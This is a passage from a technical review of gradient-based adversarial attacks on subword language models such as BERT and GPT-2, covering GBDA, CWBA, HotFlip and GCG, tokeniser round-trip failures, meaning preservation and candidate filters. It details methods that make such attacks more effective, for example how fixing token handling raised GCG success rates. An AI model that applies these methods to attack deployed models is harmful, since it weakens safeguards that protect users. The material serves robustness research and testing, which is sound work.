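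The formula takes one old vector and one new one. With the toy merges, "juicy" is [juic, y] and "icy" is [i, cy], so an attacker could still estimate the effect of swapping "juicy" for "icy" by adding the estimate for replacing juic with i to the estimate for replacing y with cy. "Succulent" has nine pieces, so if it replaces "juicy", seven of them have no old embedding to subtract and no gradient of their own. Everything later in the sentence also moves seven places to the right, which the formula ignores. An attacker could average the pieces into one vector, but the model would never receive that average.

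Michel names this problem in a footnote and leaves it for later research. For subword models, Michel's attack swaps individual tokens within the original segmentation, then joins the result into text and splits it again. The final measurement therefore uses a real input, but the program may have chosen the swap based on a token sequence that no longer exists after the second split. For example, if the text contains the misspelling "juiy", split as [jui, y], and the program replaces y with cy, the text becomes "juicy", which the tokeniser splits as [juic, y]. The program estimated the effect of changing the second token, but only the first token changed in the model's input.

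Other software avoids the difficulty by limiting what it attacks. TextAttack's gradient-based word swap, which follows an attack called HotFlip, raises an error on any model other than TextAttack's own LSTM, with a comment that the method needs a word-based tokeniser. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, left HotFlip out of a comparison because it was incompatible with recent BERT-based models, and none of the nine attacks they included picks replacements by gradient. The attack code for translation models in *all_attack_utils.py* still uses gradients to choose replacements, but it decodes and re-encodes each candidate and skips those whose tokens change.

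An attacker can also use the gradient only to find a sensitive word and then test replacements as text, as Sun and colleagues did with typos. Guo and colleagues instead search over subwords directly, as do Liu, Yu and colleagues.

### Which successes count

All these success rates depend on the assumption that the altered text keeps its original meaning. Hauser and colleagues dispute that, and estimate that 96 to 99 per cent of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning. They calculated this figure for whole attacks, which usually change several words, from ratings of single substitutions.

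They ran four attacks on an uncased BERT: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and BAE. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and BAE masks a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. For each attack, crowd workers rated on a seven-point scale whether each of 100 substitutions preserved the meaning. They saw the changed word highlighted in a short stretch of surrounding text. A substitution passed if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree".

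| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Substitutions that passed | Estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 90.5 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0 | 92.2 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 93.5 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3 | 31.5 | 3% | about 1% |

To get from the fourth column to the fifth, Hauser and colleagues required every substitution in an attack to pass. If a share $q$ of substitutions pass and a share $p(i)$ of attacks change $i$ words, then

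$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, an attack that changes two words has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, and one that changes three has about 1 per cent. The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous, since readers are less forgiving of a sentence with several odd words. But good substitutions may also cluster, because some texts have many words with close synonyms. If good substitutions always occurred together, 24 per cent of two-word attacks would pass. The exact figures of 1 to 4 per cent are therefore uncertain, but even single substitutions were rated poorly.

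Chiang and Lee reached a similar conclusion without human raters. They checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts and found that only 20.2 per cent of the replacements were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4 per cent were synonyms of some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Lists of 30 candidates from TextFooler's word vectors and from BERT contained, on average, less than one synonym in the right sense. They used WordNet to identify synonyms, which is a strict test because it excludes any near-synonym that WordNet does not list.

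The papers that introduced the attacks report much better results from human judges, partly because of the question the judges were asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate the whole altered sentence as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare long texts differing in a few words tend to call them similar without looking closely.

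Replacing a word can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it" and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. The new wording is strange, but any reader would still call the review positive. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label short reviews. Their labels matched the dataset's 88.8 per cent of the time for unaltered reviews, 85.9 per cent for TextFooler's and 71.1 per cent for BERT-Attack's. They suspected that a computer had altered 61.5 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 63.9 per cent of BERT-Attack's, compared with 21.4 per cent of the originals.

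An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the standard used to judge it. BERT-Attack's raw success rate on Yelp is 93.5 per cent. It falls to roughly 66 per cent when only examples that keep their label are counted, and to below 2 per cent when only those that keep their meaning are counted. These figures are rough because the human ratings come from other samples, but no plausible correction would close a gap that wide. A tester should decide which standard the application needs before running the attack. For a sentiment classifier, keeping the label may be enough. If the text also has to pass a human moderator, it must look natural.

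Automatic similarity rules matter almost as much. TextFooler's original program compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift a little further from the original at every step. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original text instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0 to 25.0 per cent on AG News and from 90.5 to 49.2 per cent on Yelp. With stricter thresholds for both words and sentences, it fell to 7.5 per cent on AG News and 11.1 per cent on Yelp.

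Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest. The stricter runs support this conclusion for searches like TextFooler's. The ratings alone would not be enough to support it, because these programs stop as soon as the label changes and never search for a better-worded example of the same failure.

Invalid examples also distort any study of re-segmentation. A model that changes its answer after "recommend" becomes "urge" may be responding correctly to a different sentence, however the tokeniser splits it. Poor replacements are often rare words, and rare words tend to split, so a tester who counts every success could find that split replacements change the model's answer more often even if splitting had no effect. Li and colleagues' ablation has the same weakness, because it counts label changes without checking whether the assembled words make sense.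 A fairer test would keep only the examples that human readers accept, then compare whole and split replacements of similar rarity.

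## Attacks that search over subwords, and what re-encoding undoes

Unlike attacks that replace whole words in a text, attacks that search over subwords choose token numbers first, so re-encoding can change what the model receives. Researchers have measured how often this happens for two such attacks, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which Guo and colleagues published in 2021, and CWBA, the misspelling attack that produced "boslon", which Liu, Yu and colleagues published in 2022. Both teams attacked BERT and other models in use between 2019 and 2022, and their figures apply to those models.

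### A table of token probabilities

Gradient descent makes many small changes, but there is no small change from one token to another. GBDA gets round this by adjusting probabilities instead. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ entries, it keeps a table of scores $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. A softmax turns each row into probabilities $\pi_i$ that sum to 1, so the fifth row gives every vocabulary entry's chance of appearing in fifth place. The program then feeds the model a weighted average of embeddings:

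$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j)$$

If a row gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and "fine" 0.3, the model receives a vector three tenths of the way from "good" to "fine". No token has that vector, but the model's output now varies smoothly with $\Theta$, so the program can compute a gradient.

A blend of many tokens might fool the model when no single token would. GBDA therefore uses Gumbel-softmax sampling, which adds random noise $g$ to the scores and divides by a temperature $T$ before taking the softmax:

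$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\Theta_i + g_i}{T}\right)$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each entry in the row and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose "good", "fine" and "dull" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise drawn for them is 0.1, 1.6 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.6 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 36 per cent "good", 59 per cent "fine" and 6 per cent "dull". At 0.1, it is more than 99 per cent "fine", so the blend is nearly a real token. The noise changes with every draw, and over many draws each token has the highest total at a rate that matches its probability.

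The program adjusts $\Theta$ to make a sum of three terms as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{margin}}\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \text{fluency} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot \text{dissimilarity}$$

The margin loss measures how far the model is from a confident mistake. If $\phi_k$ is the model's score for label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label, then

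$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

With $\kappa = 5$, this reaches zero only when a wrong label leads the correct one by 5. That lead probably helps an example survive re-encoding, since the label changes back only if the change in tokens removes the whole lead.

The fluency term is the text's improbability under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. That model has to share the target's vocabulary because it takes the same blends of tokens as input, so for BERT the researchers trained a new one with BERT's tokeniser. Its training data was ordinary encoded text, which never contained pairs like [jui, cy], so the fluency term may also steer the search away from unreachable sequences. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but they did show that without the term, "The European Commission" became "Thecom Commission",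 because the program had replaced a whole word with a piece that has no leading space.

The third term penalises loss of meaning, measured with BERTScore. BERTScore represents each token as a vector that reflects its context, matches each original token to the most similar token in the new text, and gives rare tokens more weight.

At the start, every score in $\Theta$ is zero except those of the original tokens, which are set to 12 or 15. With a score of 15 and GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary, each original token starts with a probability of about 98.5 per cent. The program takes 100 gradient steps, then draws real tokens from the table and turns them into text. It draws up to 100 samples for each original text and stops at the first one the model gets wrong.

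This cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.5 per cent on AG News and from 93.0 to 1.8 per cent on IMDb film reviews. Some of the successful attacks have the faults that Hauser and colleagues found in word-swapping attacks. In one printed example, EU "accession talks with Turkey" became "accession talks with Barcelona".

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still feeds blended tokens to two models that share a WordPiece vocabulary, but only to compute derivatives, so that step produces no text to re-encode.

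### What GBDA's tokenisation check measured

Guo and colleagues give the example of "juicy", which fails the round trip when the split "jui-" and "cy" comes back as "juic-" and "y". They put the "token error rate" at about 2 per cent and report that the re-encoded examples still fooled the model. They computed every accuracy figure after re-encoding, so BERT's 3.5 per cent was measured on real text. As a remedy, they suggest drawing new samples until one survives the round trip, which is a simple form of candidate filtering.

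The released program, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, decodes each sample, encodes the text again and runs the model only on the re-encoded tokens. It therefore cannot count the samples that would have worked before re-encoding but failed after it. When re-encoding spoils a sample, the program draws another. The low final accuracy shows that GBDA finds at least one working text for most inputs, but not how many samples re-encoding spoiled. Running the model on both the sampled and the re-encoded tokens for every sample would have measured this.

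The code calculates the error rate as a word error rate, a measure borrowed from speech recognition and applied here to token numbers. It is the number of substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the sampled list into the re-encoded one, divided by the length of the sampled list. Turning [jui, cy] into [juic, y] takes two substitutions, so this one re-cut word counts as two errors. GPT-2's [Th, inging], which is re-encoded as [T, hing, ing], counts as three.

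Anyone reusing this code should check the tokenisation error rate it reports before quoting it. For BERT, the program strips the special start and end markers from the sampled list but leaves them in the re-encoded one, so even a perfect round trip scores two errors, or 4.7 per cent on a 43-token text. The published 2 per cent therefore can't come from short BERT texts run through this version of the code. It may come from GPT-2, whose tokeniser adds no such markers, or from long reviews, but the paper doesn't specify which. For sentence pairs, the code compares the re-encoded text with the original input, so it also counts every deliberate replacement as a tokenisation error.

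### Replacing the middle of a word

CWBA uses the same sampling method to create misspellings. It swaps subwords instead of letters because a subword model never receives single letters, so there is no gradient with respect to them.

The program ranks the words in a text by the size of their gradients and picks the top few. Most are common words that the tokeniser keeps whole, so the program has to split them itself:

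1. It finds the longest vocabulary piece that fits at the start of the word, within the first half.
2. It finds the longest piece that fits at the end, within the second half.
3. It gives whatever remains in the middle to the ordinary tokeniser.

The tokeniser splits "Dallas" into "da", "ll" and "as". The program keeps the two outer pieces and searches for a replacement for "ll", such as "11", which gives "da11as".

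The outer pieces are long for a reason. Because BERT's tokeniser prefers the longest match, an outer piece survives only if it does not form a longer entry with its new neighbour. Liu, Yu and colleagues counted the pieces that can continue a word and compared them with all possible letter strings of the same length:

| Letters in the piece | Pieces in the vocabulary | Possible strings | Share in the vocabulary |
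|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 2 | 438 | 676 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 17,576 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,573 | 456,976 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 695 | 11,881,376 | 0.006% |

The last two shares are calculated from the counts and differ from the printed ones, which contain arithmetic errors. Adding a letter often turns a one-letter piece into another valid piece, but almost never does so for a four-letter piece. The real risk is higher than the table suggests, because vocabularies are full of common letter sequences and attackers imitate real words. Short words also limit how far the rule can be applied. "Boslon" has six letters in three pieces, which leaves two letters for each outer piece, and "bo" joined with the "s" to become "bos".

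For the middle piece, the program minimises a margin loss with $\kappa = 7$ plus two penalties, one for looking different and one for changing the length. To measure visual difference, the researchers drew every token as an image in Helvetica and compared the images with an image-recognition network. If the model still gets the text right, the program adds another word to the list and searches again. In the classification tasks, the list can grow from 2 words to 15.

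CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1 to 3.2 per cent. By the CWBA team's count, it changed about 17 characters per text, compared with 76 for GBDA. Human judges labelled 90.3 per cent of the original news texts correctly and 80.8 per cent of the altered ones, so some of the altered texts misled people too.

### How many attacks re-encoding undid

Liu, Yu and colleagues report that re-encoding split 31.2 per cent of words into different pieces. They must mean 31.2 per cent of the attacked words, because every other word had already been split by the ordinary tokeniser. Yet they report that only 3 per cent of all attacks failed because of re-encoding. They attribute 35 per cent of the failures to re-encoding and the other 65 per cent to the search not finding a good enough replacement.

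The two figures can be checked against each other. If 3 per cent of attacks failed because of re-encoding and these were 35 per cent of the failures, the overall failure rate was

$$\frac{0.03}{0.35} \approx 0.086$$

or about 8.6 per cent. This total is an inference, since the paper doesn't print it or say which datasets the tokenisation analysis covered. It is plausible, though. The paper's results on BERT imply failure rates from 3.4 per cent on AG News to 13.7 per cent on a task that labels single words in spoken commands, with an average of 7.5 per cent over eight datasets. Re-encoding can cause over a third of the failures and still matter little to the success rate, because so few attacks fail at all.

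Most re-cut misspellings evidently still worked. If every attack altered just one word, re-encoding changed 31.2 per cent of attacks and undid 3 per cent, or about one in ten of those it changed. Attacks on whole texts alter several words, so more of them contain at least one re-cut word. If each attack altered three words, and each word was re-cut independently of the others, re-encoding would have changed 67 per cent of attacks and undone fewer than one in twenty of those it changed.

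These estimates have the same limitation as GBDA's. When re-encoding spoils an attempt, CWBA adds a word and tries again, so the 3 per cent covers only attacks that never succeeded on a later attempt. Re-encoding could have spoiled a much higher share of individual attempts. The paper also doesn't explain how the causes of failure were determined.

The simplest explanation for why a misspelling still works when it is split into different pieces is that, as with ordinary typos, "boslon" is no longer "boston" however the tokeniser splits it.

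Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models on their adversarial examples mixed with the original texts. Accuracy under CWBA on AG News rose from 3.2 to 60.3 per cent, and the attack had to change 31 characters per text instead of 17. Accuracy under DeepWordBug, a black-box misspelling attack, rose from 23.7 to 57.9 per cent. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered text after this training, so any loss there is unknown. It also names DBPedia as a source of the training examples, although the results are for AG News. Training on misspellings helps, but a model could achieve this gain either by learning to interpret the fragments or by relying less on any one word.

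### Losses before the text stage

Before re-encoding, the program has to turn blends of tokens into real tokens, and this rounding can also ruin an attack. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, measured how much rounding matters on BERT. They ran three programs that minimise the same kind of loss on AG News training texts, which BERT classified with 99.6 per cent accuracy before the attack.

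| How the program gets real tokens | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Rounds every position at once | 43.7 |
| GBDA, draws repeated samples | 12.9 |
| MANGO, rounds one position, then re-optimises the rest | 2.7 |

MANGO, their own attack, can adjust the remaining blends after each rounding step to make up for the damage. The 41-point gap between MANGO and the version that rounds everything at once comes from how the two round, and is far larger than the 3 per cent of attacks that Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to re-encoding. A tester who sees an attack work on blends and fail on text should therefore test the rounded tokens separately before blaming the tokeniser. CWBA tries to limit the damage from rounding by computing its margin loss on both the blend and the blend's most likely token.

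Neither attack did as well when other researchers ran it. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran both with default settings against BERT on AG News. GBDA succeeded on 42.1 per cent of texts and CWBA on 86.7 per cent. The accuracies in the original papers imply success rates of about 96 and 97 per cent. Re-encoding probably doesn't explain GBDA's drop, because the original figure already included it. The settings are a more likely reason. The re-run's adversarial texts scored 0.93 for similarity to the original texts, against 0.80 in Guo and colleagues' own test, so the attack changed the texts less.

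### Errors per token, per word and per text

GBDA's 2 per cent and CWBA's 31.2 per cent aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. GBDA's rate covers every token in the text, including the many that the attack left unchanged, while CWBA's covers only words that the program deliberately broke up. In a 43-token text, a 2 per cent rate means 0.86 errors on average. Guo and colleagues don't report how many tokens they changed, but if GBDA had replaced five, for example, 0.86 errors would be about 17 per 100 replaced tokens.

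For a robustness test, the useful figure is usually the share of *texts* that come back changed, because the model labels whole texts. If each token independently has a 2 per cent chance of an error, a text of $n$ tokens survives intact with probability

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = 0.98^n$$

For a text of 43 tokens, roughly a short news item, the probability that the token list stays as the program sampled it is about 0.42. A seemingly negligible error rate would therefore change the list for more than half of such texts.

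Errors are not really independent, though. A re-cut word like "juicy" produces two at once, so the same number of errors falls in fewer places. A rough correction is to suppose that errors always come in pairs, which halves the exponent:

| Tokens in the text | Unchanged, independent errors | Unchanged, errors in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 43 | 42% | 65% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% |

If the errors cluster in a few badly broken texts, the share of unchanged texts is higher still, but the average error rate doesn't show whether they do. The released GBDA code stores an error rate for every sample it draws, so a tester can count the samples with a rate of zero after correcting how BERT's markers are counted. That count should use one sample per text, because a text that needed 100 draws would otherwise be counted 100 times, as it is in the average.

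An attack can still succeed when re-encoding changes its tokens. GBDA and CWBA both succeeded on most texts afterwards, even though these estimates suggest that re-encoding changed the tokens in a large share of their outputs.

### Text written for GPT-2 and read by BERT

GBDA's transfer test changes the segmentation much more. Guo and colleagues optimised the probability table on GPT-2, drew samples from it and submitted them as text to other models. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps capitals and attaches spaces to words, while the BERT model they attacked lower-cases everything and has a different vocabulary. Almost none of the original token list could survive, since even a word that both tokenisers keep whole has a different ID and embedding in each model. BERT's accuracy on AG News still fell from 95.1 to 8.8 per cent, so the attack must have worked mostly through the words it chose rather than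 through a quirk of GPT-2's token sequence.

This is not a clean control for re-encoding, because the program could try up to 1,000 samples per text and keep the first that fooled BERT. If only one sample in 200 survived the change of tokeniser, 1,000 draws would still find a success more than 99 per cent of the time:

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

The reported average of 107 queries per text roughly indicates how much the retries mattered. If the 8.8 per cent of texts that resisted the attack used all 1,000 samples, they account for 88 of the 107, and the remaining texts needed about 21 samples each. This is an inference, but the same calculation works for the paper's other transfer results. Successful samples were therefore more common than one in 200, but the first sample often failed, and nobody recorded whether the new tokens or the new model caused the failures.

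The transferred texts also differed more from the originals, with a similarity score of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the direct attack on BERT and 0.90 for the one on GPT-2. Guo and colleagues found that loosening the similarity term made examples transfer better, so part of the success comes from heavier edits.

RoBERTa, one of the other models they tested, uses the same merge list as GPT-2, so it splits the text in the same places. If a different tokeniser made these examples much less effective, RoBERTa should have been the easiest of those models to attack.

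| Target model | AG News, before and after | IMDb, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1 → 8.8 | 93.0 → 8.5 |
| ALBERT | 94.7 → 7.5 | 93.8 → 13.1 |
| XLNet | not reported | 93.8 → 12.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.7 → 10.7 | 95.2 → 17.4 |

RoBERTa was the hardest model to fool on both tasks. It may be more robust than the others, and it was also the hardest of four models for CWBA to fool on AG News, even though CWBA had full access to its weights. Differences between the models could therefore hide a modest benefit from matching tokenisers, but a large benefit would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

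## Keeping only examples that the tokeniser can produce

GBDA and CWBA scored their attacks on re-encoded text, which is the loosest check that still gives a valid result. Stricter checks remove token sequences that the tokeniser cannot produce during the attack program's search, or cover more of the model's input. The table lists the checks from loosest to strictest.

| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
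|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the finished text and test it again | One encoding and one model run per example | Effort the search wasted on unreachable sequences |
| Re-encode after every replacement | One encoding per replacement | The score that picked the replacement may belong to different tokens |
| Discard candidates that fail the round trip | One encoding per candidate, and fewer candidates to choose from | Merges with the text on either side |
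| Resample until the text is stable | Extra draws, many more for long texts | Merges with the text on either side |
| Encode the entire input as the model will receive it | A longer encoding per candidate, and an exact copy of the surrounding text | Changes that a hosted service makes out of sight |

Only programs that choose token numbers need these checks.

### Checks on the attacked text alone

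Checking only the finished text tends to make a model look more robust than it is. An example counts if it still gets the wrong label after re-encoding, but a program can use its whole budget improving a sequence that the tokeniser can't produce. If the effect disappears on re-encoding, the tester records that the model resisted, even though a search limited to sequences the tokeniser can produce might have found a working text.

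An attack that succeeded once can also fail on the second test for reasons unrelated to tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models' robustness, reports that batching texts of different lengths can change a model's output. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard library's batched output matched the one-at-a-time output in only 19 per cent of 256-token generations, and the toolbox's own code raised this to 71 per cent. A single label is probably less likely to change than a 256-token output. Still, a tester should rerun the original token list under the same settings before blaming re-encoding.

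Re-encoding after every replacement keeps the search closer to real text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, short token sequences that cause errors when added to any input. For GPT-2, the one BPE model they attacked, they decoded the trigger and encoded it again after each token replacement. They found that re-segmentation rarely affected the search, because triggers were usually three to six tokens long.

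They give no rate, but the explanation is plausible. If errors are independent, GBDA's error rate of about 2 per cent per token would leave a five-token trigger unchanged about 90 per cent of the time and a 43-token news item unchanged about 42 per cent of the time. The finding therefore does not apply to attacks that rewrite whole texts.

Re-encoding can also disrupt a search that needs a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the program has [jui, y] and replaces y with c. The text is now "juic", which the toy tokeniser encodes as the single token juic. The position the program was editing no longer exists, and the program chose c using a score for a two-token sequence that the model will never receive.

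A round-trip filter decodes each candidate to text, tokenises that text again, and discards the candidate if its tokens have changed. This happens before the program chooses among the candidates. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an implementation of a token-level attack called GCG, applies this filter by default through its filter_ids option.

Encoding takes much less computation than running a model, so the filter adds little computing time. But it rejects usable text. For example, [jui, cy] fails the round trip even though it spells "juicy", which anyone can type. Liu and colleagues found that re-encoding split 31.2 per cent of words differently but undid only 3 per cent of attacks, so many rejected candidates would probably have worked as text. The filter is convenient, but a search can also stay valid by keeping each string and scoring its canonical tokens, which are [juic, y] for "juicy".

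Resampling until stable, which Guo and colleagues suggested for GBDA, applies the same test to complete samples. If a share $p$ of samples survives the round trip, the program needs on average

$$\text{draws per stable text} = \frac{1}{p}$$

The survival estimates from the previous section imply that a 43-token text needs about 1.5 draws if errors come in pairs and 2.4 if they are independent. A 200-token text needs 7.5 to 57. Each stable text must also fool the model, so the total can be several times higher. The program therefore needs a limit on its draws.

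Vieira and colleagues compare two ways of sampling reachable sequences from a language model. The first starts again after every failure, which is slow when few samples survive but preserves the relative probabilities of the reachable sequences. The second blocks each token that would make the sequence unreachable, which is faster but changes those probabilities. The change hardly matters to a tester who only wants one working example, but it does matter if the tester reports what share of samples succeeded, because the two methods draw from different distributions.

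### When two valid segments meet

A sequence can pass every check so far and still be unreachable in its place in the input. The toy merges are enough to show this:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "jui" | [jui] |
| "c" | [c] |
| "juic" | [juic] |

Suppose the fixed part of an input ends in "jui" and the attack adds "c". Each segment passes the round trip on its own, so a program that checks them separately accepts [jui, c]. But the model receives the joined text, where merge 3 combines jui and c into the single token juic.

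If the attack adds "cy" instead, that also passes when tokenised alone, as [cy]. But the tokeniser encodes the joined text, "juicy", as [juic, y]. This changes both tokens at the join, including the one in the fixed text, which the attack was not allowed to edit.

Joins like this are common because programs assemble a model's input from parts. A chat model reads one long sequence, which software builds from a template that adds markers and labels around the instructions and each message. If a tester uses a chat model to classify news, the input might consist of a fixed instruction, the article, text that the attack appends and the template's closing text, which makes at least three joins.

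Tokenisers usually give the chat template's special markers reserved tokens and separate them out before merging, so nothing merges across them. Ordinary words, punctuation and line breaks in the template can still merge with neighbouring text. *AdversariaLLM* identifies two places where earlier software missed merges, the boundary between the fixed prompt and the attack text and the boundary between the attack text and the template. That software encoded the prompt and the attack text separately, and ran the round trip of decoding and re-encoding only on the attack text.

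A space at the join prevents some of these merges, but it can cause another mismatch. If the fixed text ends with a space and the attack's text begins with "juicy", encoding them separately leaves a lone space at the end of the fixed text. When the joined text is encoded, many tokenisers attach that space to "juicy", which may change the word's tokens.

Checking segments separately can also reject a sequence that the tokeniser would produce for the full text. Vieira and colleagues give an example from GPT-2. When the text is "Hi," followed by two line breaks and then "I", the tokeniser returns a separate token for each line break, but when the text ends after the line breaks, it returns one token for both. A filter that cuts the text there and encodes only the first part will therefore reject the two line-break tokens that the model would receive.

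Encoding the entire input removes both kinds of error. *AdversariaLLM* encodes the whole conversation at once, compares the full token list with the one the attack used, and provides tools for splitting the result back into segments. Splitting takes care because a token such as "juic" may contain characters from two segments.

The check is only as accurate as the tester's copy of the surrounding text. Users of a hosted chat model typically choose the messages but do not control how the provider joins them, so the tester has to submit the text through the service and count only the examples that succeed there. If an attacker can supply token numbers directly, a sequence can be a threat even if the tokeniser cannot produce it.

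### How many candidates the filters reject

*AdversariaLLM* compares the two kinds of filter on 3,000 runs of GCG, with 750,000 candidate sequences in total.

| | Whole conversation | Gray Swan AI's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share rejected | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Candidates rejected | 423,000 | 410,250 |
| Candidates kept | 327,000 | 339,750 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. Encoding the whole conversation rejected about 12,750 more candidates than the narrower filter did, a net difference equal to 3.8 per cent of the number that the narrower filter accepted. If the narrower filter also rejected some good candidates, as in the line-break example, it must have accepted more than 12,750 bad ones.

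The stricter filter changed the set of candidates in 94 per cent of runs, but on average it rejected only about four more of the 250 candidates per run. If those extra rejections had been spread at random, they would have affected nearly 99 per cent of runs. An unreachable candidate does harm only if the program selects it, and the paper does not report how often that happened. In some cases, however, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that had passed existing filters were unreachable.

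Both filters reject more than half of all candidates, so having no filter at all would matter far more than having the narrower one. A rejection rate this high does not require many errors per token. Take a hypothetical sequence of 20 tokens, each with the same independent chance $e$ of an error:

$$(1 - e)^{20} = 1 - 0.564 = 0.436$$

$$e = 1 - 0.436^{1/20} \approx 0.041$$

An error rate of about 4 per cent per token is enough to reject 56.4 per cent of such sequences. The error rate is about twice GBDA's, but the comparison is loose because the two attacks and their tokenisers differ.

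*AdversariaLLM* also reports attack success up to 28 per cent higher than with existing software, using the same model weights, data and attack. Besides changing the filter, the toolbox's developers corrected misaligned whitespace and faulty end-of-turn tokens, and they did not publish a separate figure for each correction. Since the new filter removes only 3.8 per cent of the candidates that the old one accepted, the other corrections may well account for most of the gain. Errors in handling tokens had made the attack look weaker than it was, and the models look safer than they were.

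### Whether checking neighbouring pairs is enough

Re-encoding a long input for every candidate is wasteful when only one token has changed. Vieira and colleagues prove that a BPE token sequence is reachable if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it passes the round trip, so a program can check the sequence two tokens at a time.

With the toy merges, [j, u, cy] contains the pairs [j, u] and [u, cy]. "Ju" encodes as [j, u] and "ucy" as [u, cy], so both pairs pass and the sequence is reachable, as the encoding of "jucy". The sequence [jui, c, y] fails on both pairs because "juic" encodes as [juic] and "cy" as [cy].

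In the proof, BPE encoding starts from single characters, and a sequence fails the round trip only if some merge joins characters from two neighbouring tokens. Before the first such merge, the tokeniser has joined characters only within each token, so it has applied the same merges to those two neighbours, in the same order, as it would if it were encoding them alone. The same merge would therefore cross the boundary when the tokeniser encodes just that pair. Conversely, if a merge crosses the boundary when the pair is encoded alone, the same reasoning shows that the tokeniser cannot produce that pair in any longer text.

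The theorem assumes that each token encodes to itself when it stands alone, but some vocabularies contain tokens that don't. Removing them would not change how the tokeniser encodes any text, but a program that picks tokens by ID has to exclude them.

Under this rule, if two segments have each passed, the program can check their join by testing only the last token of the first with the first token of the second. Replacing one token inside a sequence that already passes creates at most two new pairs to test.

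Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) independently reached a related result in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They show that a language model can generate a canonical sequence only if the partial sequence is canonical at every step. Once a program has produced [jui, c], no later token can make the sequence canonical, so the program can reject it immediately.

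The pair rule also suggests another reading of the 56.4 per cent. The calculation above treated all 20 tokens as equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that each candidate differs by one token from a sequence that already passes, and that its two new pairs fail independently. The failure rate per new pair would then be

$$1 - \sqrt{0.436} \approx 0.34$$

or about one in three. Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2's merges allow almost all of its roughly 2.5 billion possible pairs, so random replacements would rarely fail in that vocabulary. Attack programs may favour word fragments that merge with their neighbours, or many rejections may come from spaces and damaged characters rather than merges. The GCG runs may also have used tokenisers that allow fewer pairs.

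Real tokenisers break the pair rule in some places because they split text into pretokens before BPE begins. In GPT-2, two line-break tokens fail as a pair but are correct when "I" follows, so adding text can make an unreachable sequence reachable. Vieira and colleagues found such errors with both GPT-2 and Llama tokenisers, and added a small list of exceptions from ordinary text that their test had wrongly rejected. These exceptions occasionally let an unreachable sequence through. Testing pairs is therefore a good way to screen many candidates quickly, but any that a tester intends to report still need a full encoding.

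The rule also fails for other kinds of tokeniser. Suppose a tokeniser always takes the longest matching prefix and has only the tokens a, b, c and abc. Both pairs in the sequence [a, b, c] pass, because neither "ab" nor "bc" is a token, but the whole text encodes as [abc]. This could not happen with a trained BPE tokeniser, because it builds abc by merging two parts. One of those parts would be ab or bc, so one of the pairs would fail. A Unigram tokeniser has the same problem as the longest-prefix one if it gives abc a high enough probability. For WordPiece and Unigram models, testers should encode the full text.

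Byte-level tokenisers need one more test, which checks that the tokens decode to valid text. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character, and a token can end partway through a character. A token sequence that contains only the first three bytes of a four-byte emoji may pass a test on bytes even though it is not valid text. Many libraries hide the resulting decoding error by dropping the bytes or inserting a replacement symbol. Vieira and colleagues wrote their own BPE code partly to avoid this. If the attacker sends text, the tester should set the decoder to report errors and reject any sequence that causes one.

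### What to log and report

Errors in the text surrounding an attack can invalidate its results long after it has run. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports a defect in the chat template used for evaluation, which meant that every attack had to be rerun against every saved version of the models. The paper also reports a check confirming that the template used in training matched the model's own, token for token. Captions in the appendix identify the tables that have not been re-evaluated.

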